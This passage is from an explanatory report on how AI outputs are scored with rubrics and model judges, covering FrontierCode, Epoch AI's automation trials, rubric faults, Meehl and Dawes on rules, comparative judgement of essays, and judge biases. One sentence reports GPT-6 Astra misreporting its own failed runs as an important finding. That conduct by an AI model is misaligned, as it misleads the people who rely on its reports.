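| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

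Some of the drop in scores may come just from having more blockers, so the lower scores don't mean the models got worse. Suppose a change has a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, and the chances are independent. About 60% of changes would meet all of them if there were ten blockers, and about 49% if there were fourteen.

A score like 45.5% could also come from quite different results. Half the attempts might pass every blocker and average 91% of the marks, or 65% might pass and average 70%. A company that wants code it can merge without further work would prefer the model that passes more often, so the pass rate, which Cognition reports separately, would be more useful to it.

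Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that the company's own model, SWE-2, scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1, at a much lower price. A month and a half later, FrontierCode 2.0 cut that score by more than half and moved SWE-2 from third to sixth among the eight models. This is some evidence that Cognition didn't design version 2.0 to favour its own model.

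Outsiders still can't check the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page in the research group's benchmark directory, labels that version "Not enough info". Secrecy is a reasonable precaution, but readers have to trust a company that competes with the firms it is ranking.

### Why 65% of the criteria is not 65% of the work

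FrontierCode gives no partial credit to a change that fails a blocker, but Epoch AI's automation reports give partial credit, so their percentages should be interpreted differently.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees.

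Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean the task was ready to automate, but that 65% is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected any of this work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

One reason is that some criteria are easier to meet than others. The models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report like this can meet criteria for structure, charts and clear writing and still be worse than no report, because it would mislead readers.

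An average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A model that completed seven of the 11 tasks perfectly and failed the other four completely would score 64%, and Epoch could hand over those seven tasks to it. A model that met 64% of the criteria on every task would get the same score, but someone would have to check and repair its work on all 11, without knowing in advance which criteria it had missed. The October results were much closer to the second case.

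The scores may also understate what AI can do for Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average will be a poor measure of how much of the group's work AI has taken over.

In November, Hong reported average scores for newer models, including 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch still had no task that it could hand over without checking, though the gain of about 17 points in the top score may well have reduced the repair work. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. It therefore matters whose standard the rubric describes, as well as how many of its criteria a model meets.

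### Faults in the criteria themselves

The bank's rubric gave full marks to a confusing reply because it was missing a criterion. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine faults of this kind. Some make the marking inconsistent, such as vague wording, criteria that nobody can verify, and criteria that combine several requirements. Others make a rubric measure the wrong thing even when everyone marks it the same way. Four of these are easy to illustrate with the bank's replies:

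- A *rigid* criterion accepts only one way of doing something. "Uses the words 'within 30 days'" would fail a reply that says "by 30 June".
- A *redundant* criterion repeats another. If the bank added "Tells the customer when to apply by" for 2 more marks, the deadline would count for 4 marks out of 12 instead of 2 out of 10.
- A *misaligned* criterion asks for something that the task doesn't need, such as a mention of the bank's savings accounts.
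- A *surface-level* criterion can be met without doing the job. "Mentions a deadline" would give marks to a reply with the wrong date. Aich and colleagues call this kind of criterion "hackable".

To measure the effects of such faults, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics that human experts had written and deliberately damaged them. Half the rubrics came from GDPval, a test built on professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. They measured the damage partly with a *content validity ratio*, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of N experts decides whether each criterion is essential, and the ratio is:

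CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here n is the number of experts who call the criterion essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does and −1 if nobody does. On a panel of five, four votes give 0.6 and two give −0.2.

When half of a rubric's criteria had one of these three faults, the average ratio fell considerably:

| Fault | Change in GDPval rubrics | Change in Terminal-Bench rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | −0.87 | −0.42 |
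| Surface-level | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Misaligned | −0.65 | −0.45 |

The GDPval rubrics probably suffered more because they describe written work, and criteria written in ordinary prose leave more room for these faults.

Redundant criteria hardly affected the ratio. This makes sense, because a second copy of an essential criterion looks just as essential as the first. Removing criteria didn't affect the ratio much either, since the ones that remained were still sound. So if the bank asked a panel to review its five criteria one at a time, the panel might approve them all without noticing that none of them covered clarity. It would be better to ask the panel to list what a good reply needs before showing it the rubric.

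Combining criteria made the rubric harder to mark but improved another measure, the average relevance of its criteria. A criterion such as "Gives the rule, the deadline and the link" is relevant to more of the task than any of its parts. A company that generated rubrics automatically and kept those with the highest average relevance would therefore tend to end up with long, complicated criteria.

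The weights can be wrong even if every criterion is sound. Aich and colleagues compared the experts' original weights with the panel's votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could make the comparison, the panel tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential. For each rubric, they also calculated the largest share of the total score that a piece of work could keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel called essential. These shares averaged 95%, partly because the rubrics are long. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, even a serious failure on one removes only 5% of the total score, unless that criterion is also a hard requirement.

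The panel behind all these figures was simulated by a language model, GPT-5.5, which played five experts for each task. For a task on emergency heart care, for example, it played a cardiologist, the medical director of an ambulance service and three others. Five roles played by one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five real specialists. Where the human experts and GPT-5.5 disagreed about which criteria mattered most, the human experts may have been right. The experiment shows that the damage Aich and colleagues introduced leaves recognisable traces, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics have their weights backwards.

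Aich and colleagues also tested whether software could identify which of eight faults they had introduced into a rubric. A simple statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric was right 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubric and the task, was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. But the classifier had an advantage, because its measurements compared each damaged rubric with the original. An assessor checking the bank's rubric would have no such original.

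### Testing a criterion on actual replies

A bad criterion may be easier to find by looking at the replies it rewards. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is "Canberra" and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores two out of three, while a correct answer that meets neither scores one. Giving correctness more weight or making it a hard requirement would fix this ranking, but removing the style criteria would be simpler if nobody needs them.

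Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether a criterion is needed. The obvious test, which compares a good reply with a copy edited to fail the criterion, can mislead because the edit may spoil the reply in other ways. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is a prime number, and the criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. Removing the steps may leave only the bare answer, which looks worse because it has no explanation, so the criterion seems necessary when it isn't.

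The method adds a second comparison. It starts with the best possible reply that doesn't meet the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", which explains the answer in a single step. This reply is then edited to include a second step. If the edit doesn't improve the reply, the criterion is unnecessary. The method keeps a criterion only if the version that meets it wins both comparisons.

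In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. Two other models then had to pick the better rubric. When they compared the text of the HealthBench rubrics, they were right only 40% and 15% of the time, worse than guessing. When they compared replies written to satisfy each rubric, they were right 91% and 76% of the time. Both models also improved on the other two benchmarks, but by less. Language models wrote and judged the replies, so it would be useful to repeat the test with people.

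The bank could test its greeting this way. It would write the best reply it can without a greeting, add "Hello, and thanks for getting in touch" to a copy, and ask customers which they prefer. It should test different situations separately, since customers with a routine question may like the greeting while those reporting a stolen card may find it a waste of time. If so, a rubric that scores greetings the same way in every conversation would be wrong for one of the groups.

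## Itemised scoring compared with overall judgement

The bank's refund rubric gave a confusing reply a higher score than a clear one. The bank could keep adding criteria until such errors stop, or it could abandon *itemised scoring* and ask experienced staff for an *overall judgement*. Itemised scoring marks each criterion separately and combines the marks by a rule, while an overall judgement is a single verdict on the whole reply. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, mostly for predictions about patients, prisoners and students, and the evidence has tended to favour rules. But some people who study the marking of student work think preset criteria distort markers' judgement.

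### Why simple rules often beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, someone thinks over the evidence informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula or other fixed procedure turns the evidence into a prediction. As Grove and Meehl explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, both methods can use the same evidence, including an interviewer's ratings. The mechanical method may therefore still depend heavily on human judgement, because it replaces only the last step, in which somebody weighs everything up. A rubric works the same way when people mark the criteria.

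Formulas have a consistent but not huge advantage over expert judgement. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the share of studies that favoured the clinicians at no more than 5%. So the two methods did about equally well in about half of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical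 methods.

The formulas can be surprisingly crude. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), distinguished "proper" linear models, whose weights are chosen to fit past data as closely as possible, from "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen some other way. The simplest improper model gives every item the same weight, and Dawes found that even this beat expert intuition. One such model predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports a small dataset in which all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the rule was right about 40 of the 42 couples.

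In another of Dawes's examples, from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff gave the same students some years later. An equally weighted sum of three items in the application had a correlation of 0.48 with those later ratings.

Dawes thought experts are good at knowing what to look for and at judging each item, but bad at combining those judgements in their heads. A formula always combines them the same way. Equal weights work well because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns that won't recur in the next sample.

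Itemising can also help when nobody will ever learn the right answer. Dawes discusses a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a bullet with more stopping power and critics feared that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides were judging each bullet as a whole. Researchers split the question. Officials and citizens considered how much stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders should matter, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. Giving the three equal weight led to a bullet that did better than the existing one on both stopping power and injury. The bank could split its question about tone in the same way, with bereaved customers deciding how much warmth matters and trained raters judging how warm each reply is.

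### Noise, and judging the whole last

Overall judgement is also prone to "noise", which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define in their book *Noise* (2021) as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. At one insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, while managers had expected a difference of about 10%. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case.

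A rule removes some of this noise, because the same marks always produce the same total. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein still leave room for intuition. They recommend splitting a decision into parts, scoring each part on its own evidence, and only then forming a view of the whole, because an overall view formed first tends to influence how people judge everything else.

Kahneman had tried this in the 1950s as a psychologist in the Israeli army, which interviewed recruits to predict how well they would do as soldiers. The existing interviews, which ended in a general impression, were nearly useless. In Kahneman's version, interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving on to the next. Then they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier, and gave an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted officers' later evaluations of the recruits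 much better than the old interviews had, and the overall score did just as well. The interviewers' intuition seems to have improved because they had to gather the evidence properly first.

Scoring individual items before making an overall judgement is unsuitable for testing whether the items predict that judgement. Harford advises asking couples how happy they are before they count arguments, because the count may change their answer. One woman did the count and decided to file for divorce. The count may have shown her something true about her marriage, or made her overlook everything she hadn't counted. To test whether its rubric agrees with people's overall judgement, the bank should likewise get that judgement from people who haven't seen the rubric.

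### Sadler's case against preset criteria

The Australian education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that criteria fixed in advance cannot fully capture the quality of complex student work. The argument has several steps, which are easy to apply to a letter the bank might send to a widower:

1. Any list of criteria is a selection. Experienced markers could name dozens of things that make a letter good, and no practical rubric has room for them all.
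2. The criteria overlap. If a letter sounds stiff, a marker may take marks off for warmth, tact and natural phrasing, so one fault counts three times.
3. Some criteria become relevant only when someone reads the work. Nobody at the bank may have thought to prohibit the sentence "Your wife has been removed", but any reader will see what is wrong with it.
4. The parts can add up to the wrong verdict. Two plain sentences may be exactly right for the widower although they earn few marks, while a letter that meets every criterion may read like a form.

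When the itemised total conflicts with the marker's overall judgement, the marker can report a total they don't believe or adjust the marks until the total looks right. If they adjust the marks, the overall judgement has determined the score, and the rubric only appears to explain it.

Sadler thought that improving a rubric, as the bank might try to do, would never be finished, because new criteria bring new overlaps and markers have to interpret them too. Sadler preferred markers to judge the whole work and then explain their verdict using whichever criteria matter in that case. Students would learn what quality looks like by judging many pieces of work themselves.

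Overlap is probably the least serious of these problems. When criteria tend to rise and fall together, changing their weights often has little effect on the ranking, which is partly why Dawes's equal weights do so well. Missing criteria are harder to deal with, and Meehl recognised a version of the problem. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we know that the professor has just broken a leg. We should ignore the formula. But people are too quick to see such exceptions, and experts who are free to override a formula have generally done so too often and made their predictions worse.

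Sadler's argument also rests on teachers' experience of totals that seem wrong, rather than on a count of how often this happens or a test of whether the total or the teacher's judgement was right. Meehl's clinicians were also confident in their judgement, so the teachers' confidence is not enough to show that they were right.

### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) provides experimental evidence for Sadler's side. In its first study, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students' ratings had a correlation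 of 0.55 with the experts' ranking among those who had not analysed the jams, and 0.11 among those who had.

Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give those reasons too much weight. Another possible explanation is that students forgot some of the flavours, because most tasted all five jams before giving their reasons. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is far too few to prove anything. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written.

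The second study, which is closer to scoring with a rubric, compared 243 students' preferences among college courses with expert opinion. Some students analysed the reasons for their preferences, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with the experts than a control group did. Rating all the attributes also made students see less difference between the courses. A long rubric may have the same effect on a marker, because almost any reply has some good points and some bad ones.

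Experts are an odd standard for taste, since a student who enjoys the worst-rated jam hasn't made a mistake. How students later feel about their own choices is a better standard, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used it. They had students choose a poster to take home, some after analysing their reasons. Three weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

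Researchers have mostly tested the idea on new tasks rather than repeating the jam study, and the results are mixed. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at an "intuitive" task and better at an "analytic" one. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, found no significant effect when people gave reasons before rating their options. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a book chapter on predicting tournaments, describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which basketball enthusiasts predicted the winners of eight games. Those who went by intuition were right 70.4% of the time, and those who listed three reasons for each prediction were right 65.2% of the time. The difference is less than half a game out of eight,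 but it suggests that the problem extends beyond matters of taste.

None of this means that people should leave the decision to their unconscious. An early experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues seemed to support doing so, because 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting puzzle, compared with 25% after careful thought. But The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers failed to replicate the effect, and a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction.

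The jam and basketball studies are also compatible with Meehl's. People in these experiments listed considerations and then combined them in their heads, a step Dawes thought people do badly. His rules combine the considerations by arithmetic. The betting market did better than both groups of basketball enthusiasts, at 78.1%. The bank can therefore still ask raters for a reason for each score, to catch mistakes, but it should do so after they have given the score.

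### When the standard is itself a judgement

Most of the evidence for rules comes from predictions that researchers could check against something outside the judgement, such as a diagnosis or a grade. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, made the claim about "codable" outcomes predicted from "codable" evidence, meaning things that people can express as numbers. The bank will never have an outside check on whether the tone of a letter was right, whereas a parole board can find out whether a prisoner reoffended.

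This makes it easy to set up a test that only one method can win. If the standard is an expert's overall judgement, a rubric can at best match the expert, and the reverse is true if the standard is the rubric. The bank could not learn from either test which method is better.

But a standard can consist of judgements and still be independent of the methods being tested. The Oregon staff who rated graduate students had taught them, and the officers who evaluated Kahneman's recruits had commanded them, so both groups knew far more than the people making the predictions. For the bank's letters, the closest equivalent is probably the average verdict of a large group of recently bereaved customers. The bank could have one set of employees score new letters with the rubric and another set judge them as a whole, then see which set of scores predicts the customers' average better. The rubric scores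 might well do so, because one employee's overall judgement contains much more noise than the average of many customers' verdicts.

The result would apply only to the kinds of letter tested. A rubric that predicts customers' views of ordinary letters may still fail on the kind of unusual letter Sadler worried about, so someone should read the letters where the rubric total and the overall judgement differ most.

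If the bank has no independent standard, it cannot show that the rubric has improved anyone's judgement. It has replaced the question of whether the tone is right with the question of whether the reply is polite, plain and calm. That may be sensible, especially if the bank has to treat thousands of customers alike, but the bank should then claim only that its replies are polite, plain and calm.

### Comparing whole essays in schools

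School examinations provide a test of overall judgement against a partly independent standard. In *comparative judgement*, teachers read two essays and decide which is better, without giving marks. The Bradley-Terry model then turns many such choices into scores, as it does for chatbots. Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed the method in 2004 as an alternative to marking. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) sets out the argument that adding up many "micro-judgements", as marking does, tends to favour reliability over validity.

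Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, which is very high for essays. The software paired essays adaptively, using the results so far to choose essays of similar quality. This saves effort, because we learn little from comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one, but it also makes the results look more reliable than they are.

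Suppose all the essays are equally good and teachers choose between them at random. Some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs early winners with each other and early losers with each other, which leaves few comparisons that could show the two groups are equally good. As a result, luck spreads the scores too widely. This inflates reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that doesn't come from error. If the variance should be 4 and error accounts for 1 of it, the reliability is 0.75. If luck raises the variance to 9 and the model's estimate of the error stays the same, the reliability appears to be 0.89, even though the teachers' judgements haven't improved.

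Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, measured the effect on English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. This fell to 0.84 when they accounted for how far the scale had stretched, which they estimated by comparing every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study with random pairs gave 0.72.

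Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), used the same 150 essays to compare these methods with ordinary marking under a detailed mark scheme. They checked how well each set of scores matched the pupils' results in English coursework and English literature:

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
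|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two markers | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Average of 17 markers | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Adaptive pairing had much higher reported reliability than random pairing, but random pairing matched the outside results slightly better. Both did better than a single marker. Adjusting for each marker's strictness raised a single marker's figures to 0.51 and 0.58, level with adaptive pairing.

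Benton and Gallacher then tested whether comparing essays side by side improves judgement. For each pair in the random study, they replaced the judge's choice with whichever essay one of the 17 markers had given the higher mark. These artificial comparisons predicted the outside results about as well as the real ones, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.65. The benefit of comparative judgement therefore seems to come from collecting many opinions and combining them well. Two markers took about 14 minutes per essay to match what random pairs achieved in 23.5. The marking times are rough because they come from examiners' own estimates.

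The overall comparisons and the marks also measured nearly the same thing. Scores from random pairs had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the 17 markers. Even if both methods measured the same quality and the marks were perfectly reliable, noise in the comparisons would limit the correlation to about 0.85 (√0.72). For these essays, the gap Sadler described between the marks and the whole must usually have been small. However, the people comparing essays were experienced markers of the same paper, so they may have had the mark scheme in mind. People who had never seen a mark scheme might have preferred different essays.

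### Itemised scores for AI writing

Many researchers who evaluate AI have moved towards itemised scoring. One reason, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), is that a single score gives no explanation and doesn't help a developer find the fault. The most useful test would have the same people score the same AI outputs both ways, but such studies are hard to find. Research on essay scoring gives some idea of what to expect.

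*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) used a Korean writing rubric to compare essays by language models and students. The models scored 18.35 points higher, and two formal criteria, on which scores were close to the maximum, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The average of three readers' scores had a reliability of 0.821 for the total, but only 0.405 for creativity and 0.231 for natural Korean phrasing. By the usual formula, a single reader's score for natural phrasing would have had a reliability of about 0.09, which means it was almost all noise. A company could truthfully report that its model had outscored students on a reliable rubric, and only the separate scores for each criterion would show that the readers hardly agreed about whether its Korean sounded natural.

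Separate scores are much less useful if markers form a general impression and repeat it for every criterion, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined writing by language learners and found that human scores for different aspects were strongly correlated with scores for the whole. When language models gave only an overall score, that score sometimes matched the human scores for a particular aspect better than the models' own scores for that aspect did. A halo effect could explain this, but good writers also tend to do well on most aspects of writing. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found signs that human assessors judged nine criteria largely independently, so a halo effect isn't inevitable.

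The bank could check for a halo effect by changing only one thing in a reply. If it adds a wrong deadline to a warm, clear reply and the marks for warmth fall too, its markers are probably scoring their general impression.

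## Language models as judges

Essay markers take about seven minutes per essay, and the bank's assistant may send thousands of replies a day. A developer that wants every reply scored usually uses another language model, called a *model judge*. The judge can apply a rubric, as in HealthBench, or give an overall judgement. It is far cheaper than a panel of raters, but someone has to find out how often it is wrong and in which direction.

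### How a model judge is run

Suppose the bank wants to know what share of its assistant's replies have the right tone. It writes a prompt that contains the customer's message, the assistant's reply and the criteria, which might be "polite, plain and calm" with a sentence explaining each word. The prompt also specifies the form of the answer, such as a pass or fail, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two replies. A program sends this prompt to the judge for each reply and collects the answers.

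A judge comparing two replies may favour whichever comes first, so the assessor should run each pair in both orders. The assessor can then count a win only if the same reply wins both times, or ask the judge for probabilities and average them. If the judge gives reply A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, much as asking more raters does, but it doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

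All these settings can change the result. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that AI makes it easy to produce many measures of the same concept by varying the rubric, the model or the prompt, and that these measures can support different conclusions. If the bank tried twenty prompts and reported only the one with the highest pass rate, it would be doing much the same as a developer who tests many versions of a model in the arena and publishes only the best score. The bank should choose the prompt before it sees the results.

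### Early agreement with people

Model judges became popular largely because of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared them with human judges. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had also compared. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

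A language model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still serve many of them badly, because people often disagree when tastes differ. Suppose that for every pair of replies, 70% of customers prefer one and 30% the other. Two customers picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks the more popular reply will agree with a random customer 70% of the time, even though it ignores the preference of 30% of customers on every pair.

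A judge's agreement with people also depends on which chatbots are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people much more often when one chatbot was far stronger than the other. Developers now mostly want to compare systems that are close in quality, where a judge's mistakes matter most.

A judge's agreement with people on one task is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another, so each new use needs its own check. Evaluators often omit this check. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The survey deliberately included known kinds of failure, so the true share could be lower.

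### Stories and research proposals

Two 2025 studies of creative writing reached very different figures for how often language models agree with human preferences. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues used pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, where readers' votes showed which story was more popular. The best judge without special training for the task picked the more popular story 73% of the time. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues used 1,800 pairs of texts matched for factual accuracy, correctness and length. Judges without special training agreed with the human preference only 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than chance.

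The studies used different texts and different readers, so the matching may not explain the whole gap. But it probably explains some of it, because a judge can score well on ordinary pairs by detecting errors or comparing length, without assessing style. Ying and colleagues also found that models that were trained on human preferences and wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%. Models can therefore agree with people about style, at least with the kind of reader who supplied the labels.

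*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models' professional taste by asking them to decide which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before these discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researcher held with "strong" confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a researcher with strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

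Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. They used one score for each proposal, from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, so a pair's two scores often came from different people. When they used only pairs where the same researcher had scored both proposals, the estimate was 83%, but this covered just 50 pairs.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst scored 41%. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing, and the ranking of the models means little. Baig and colleagues think that future models could do as well as people.

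The results depended heavily on how Baig and colleagues ran the judge. Giving Fable 5 the rubric the researchers had used raised its score from 46% to 60%. Letting it reason for longer also helped. Adding examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models, but others picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Each proposal was prompted by an imagined question from a researcher, and the models made the especially clear mistake of focusing on how well the proposal answered it, against the rubric's instructions. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 matched the label only 31% of the time with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. On the 74 pairs with different questions, it matched the label 69% of the time with the questions shown. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but five of the models improved by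 17 points on average when they couldn't see the question.

Other differences are harder to call mistakes. Fable 5's choices correlated strongly with its ratings of which proposal was more important (0.75), while the researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.23). The labels correlated more with novelty than Fable 5's choices did (0.36 versus 0.12). The model may have a poor sense of what is important, or the researchers may have overvalued new ideas.

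When the researchers published a summary of *TASTE* online, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal, plus four to discuss it, and the models had no discussion. So the benchmark measures how well models predict fairly quick expert opinions, and we don't know how often those opinions were right.

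### Position

To measure position bias, an assessor swaps the two outputs and sees how much the verdict changes. But the verdict may also change when the judge simply reads the same prompt again, so the assessor needs both figures. Baig and colleagues measured both for each model, as the average change in the probability it gave to a proposal:

| Model | Change after swapping the order (points) | Change after repeating the same order (points) | Agreement with the labels |
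|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 8 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 9 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 16 | 52% |

For Fable 5 and Kimi K3, swapping the order made no more difference than asking again, so they showed no sign of position bias. For Opus 4.6, most of the change came from the swap. Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders throughout, which cancels a steady preference for the first position. Even so, models that were more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers (a correlation of −0.46 across the 19 models). Sensitivity to order may mean that the judge has no firm basis for choosing.

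The test itself can also be biased towards one position. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, describe a set of paired images, brands, books and technology items in which experts had marked one item in each pair as better. The better items were skewed towards one side (0.916), so a judge that always chose that side would have scored very well. After they assigned the sides at random, the split was 49.5% to 50.5%. They also removed file names, which could have revealed the better item.

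### Preference for its own outputs

A model that rates its own replies highly may be biased, or its replies may be better. To tell the difference, an assessor needs human ratings of the same replies. Suppose a judge gives its own replies an average of 4.5 and a rival's 4.0, while people give them 4.2 and 4.0. People also rate the judge's replies higher, but by 0.2 points instead of 0.5. The other 0.3 points suggest self-preference, assuming that people and the judge use the scale in the same way.

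*Play Favorites*, which had three trained raters score each text, used a statistical model to avoid that assumption. It compared nine judges on more than 5,000 outputs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings justified, and they also favoured other models from the same company.

Those models are now old, and comparable measurements for the models of late 2026 are hard to find. The bank can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different company than the one that built its assistant. TASTE avoids the problem because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair.

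### Leniency

A lenient judge passes work that people would reject. An assessor can measure this by giving the judge outputs that people have already found to be bad. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that model judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Their main test used comments on school pupils' computer programs, where mistakes are fairly clear, so the judges' leniency was not just a difference in taste.

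Leniency is easy to miss when most outputs are good, because a judge that passes everything will then agree with people most of the time. Model judges also tend to favour long answers, as arena voters do, so they may be especially likely to pass bad replies that are long.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

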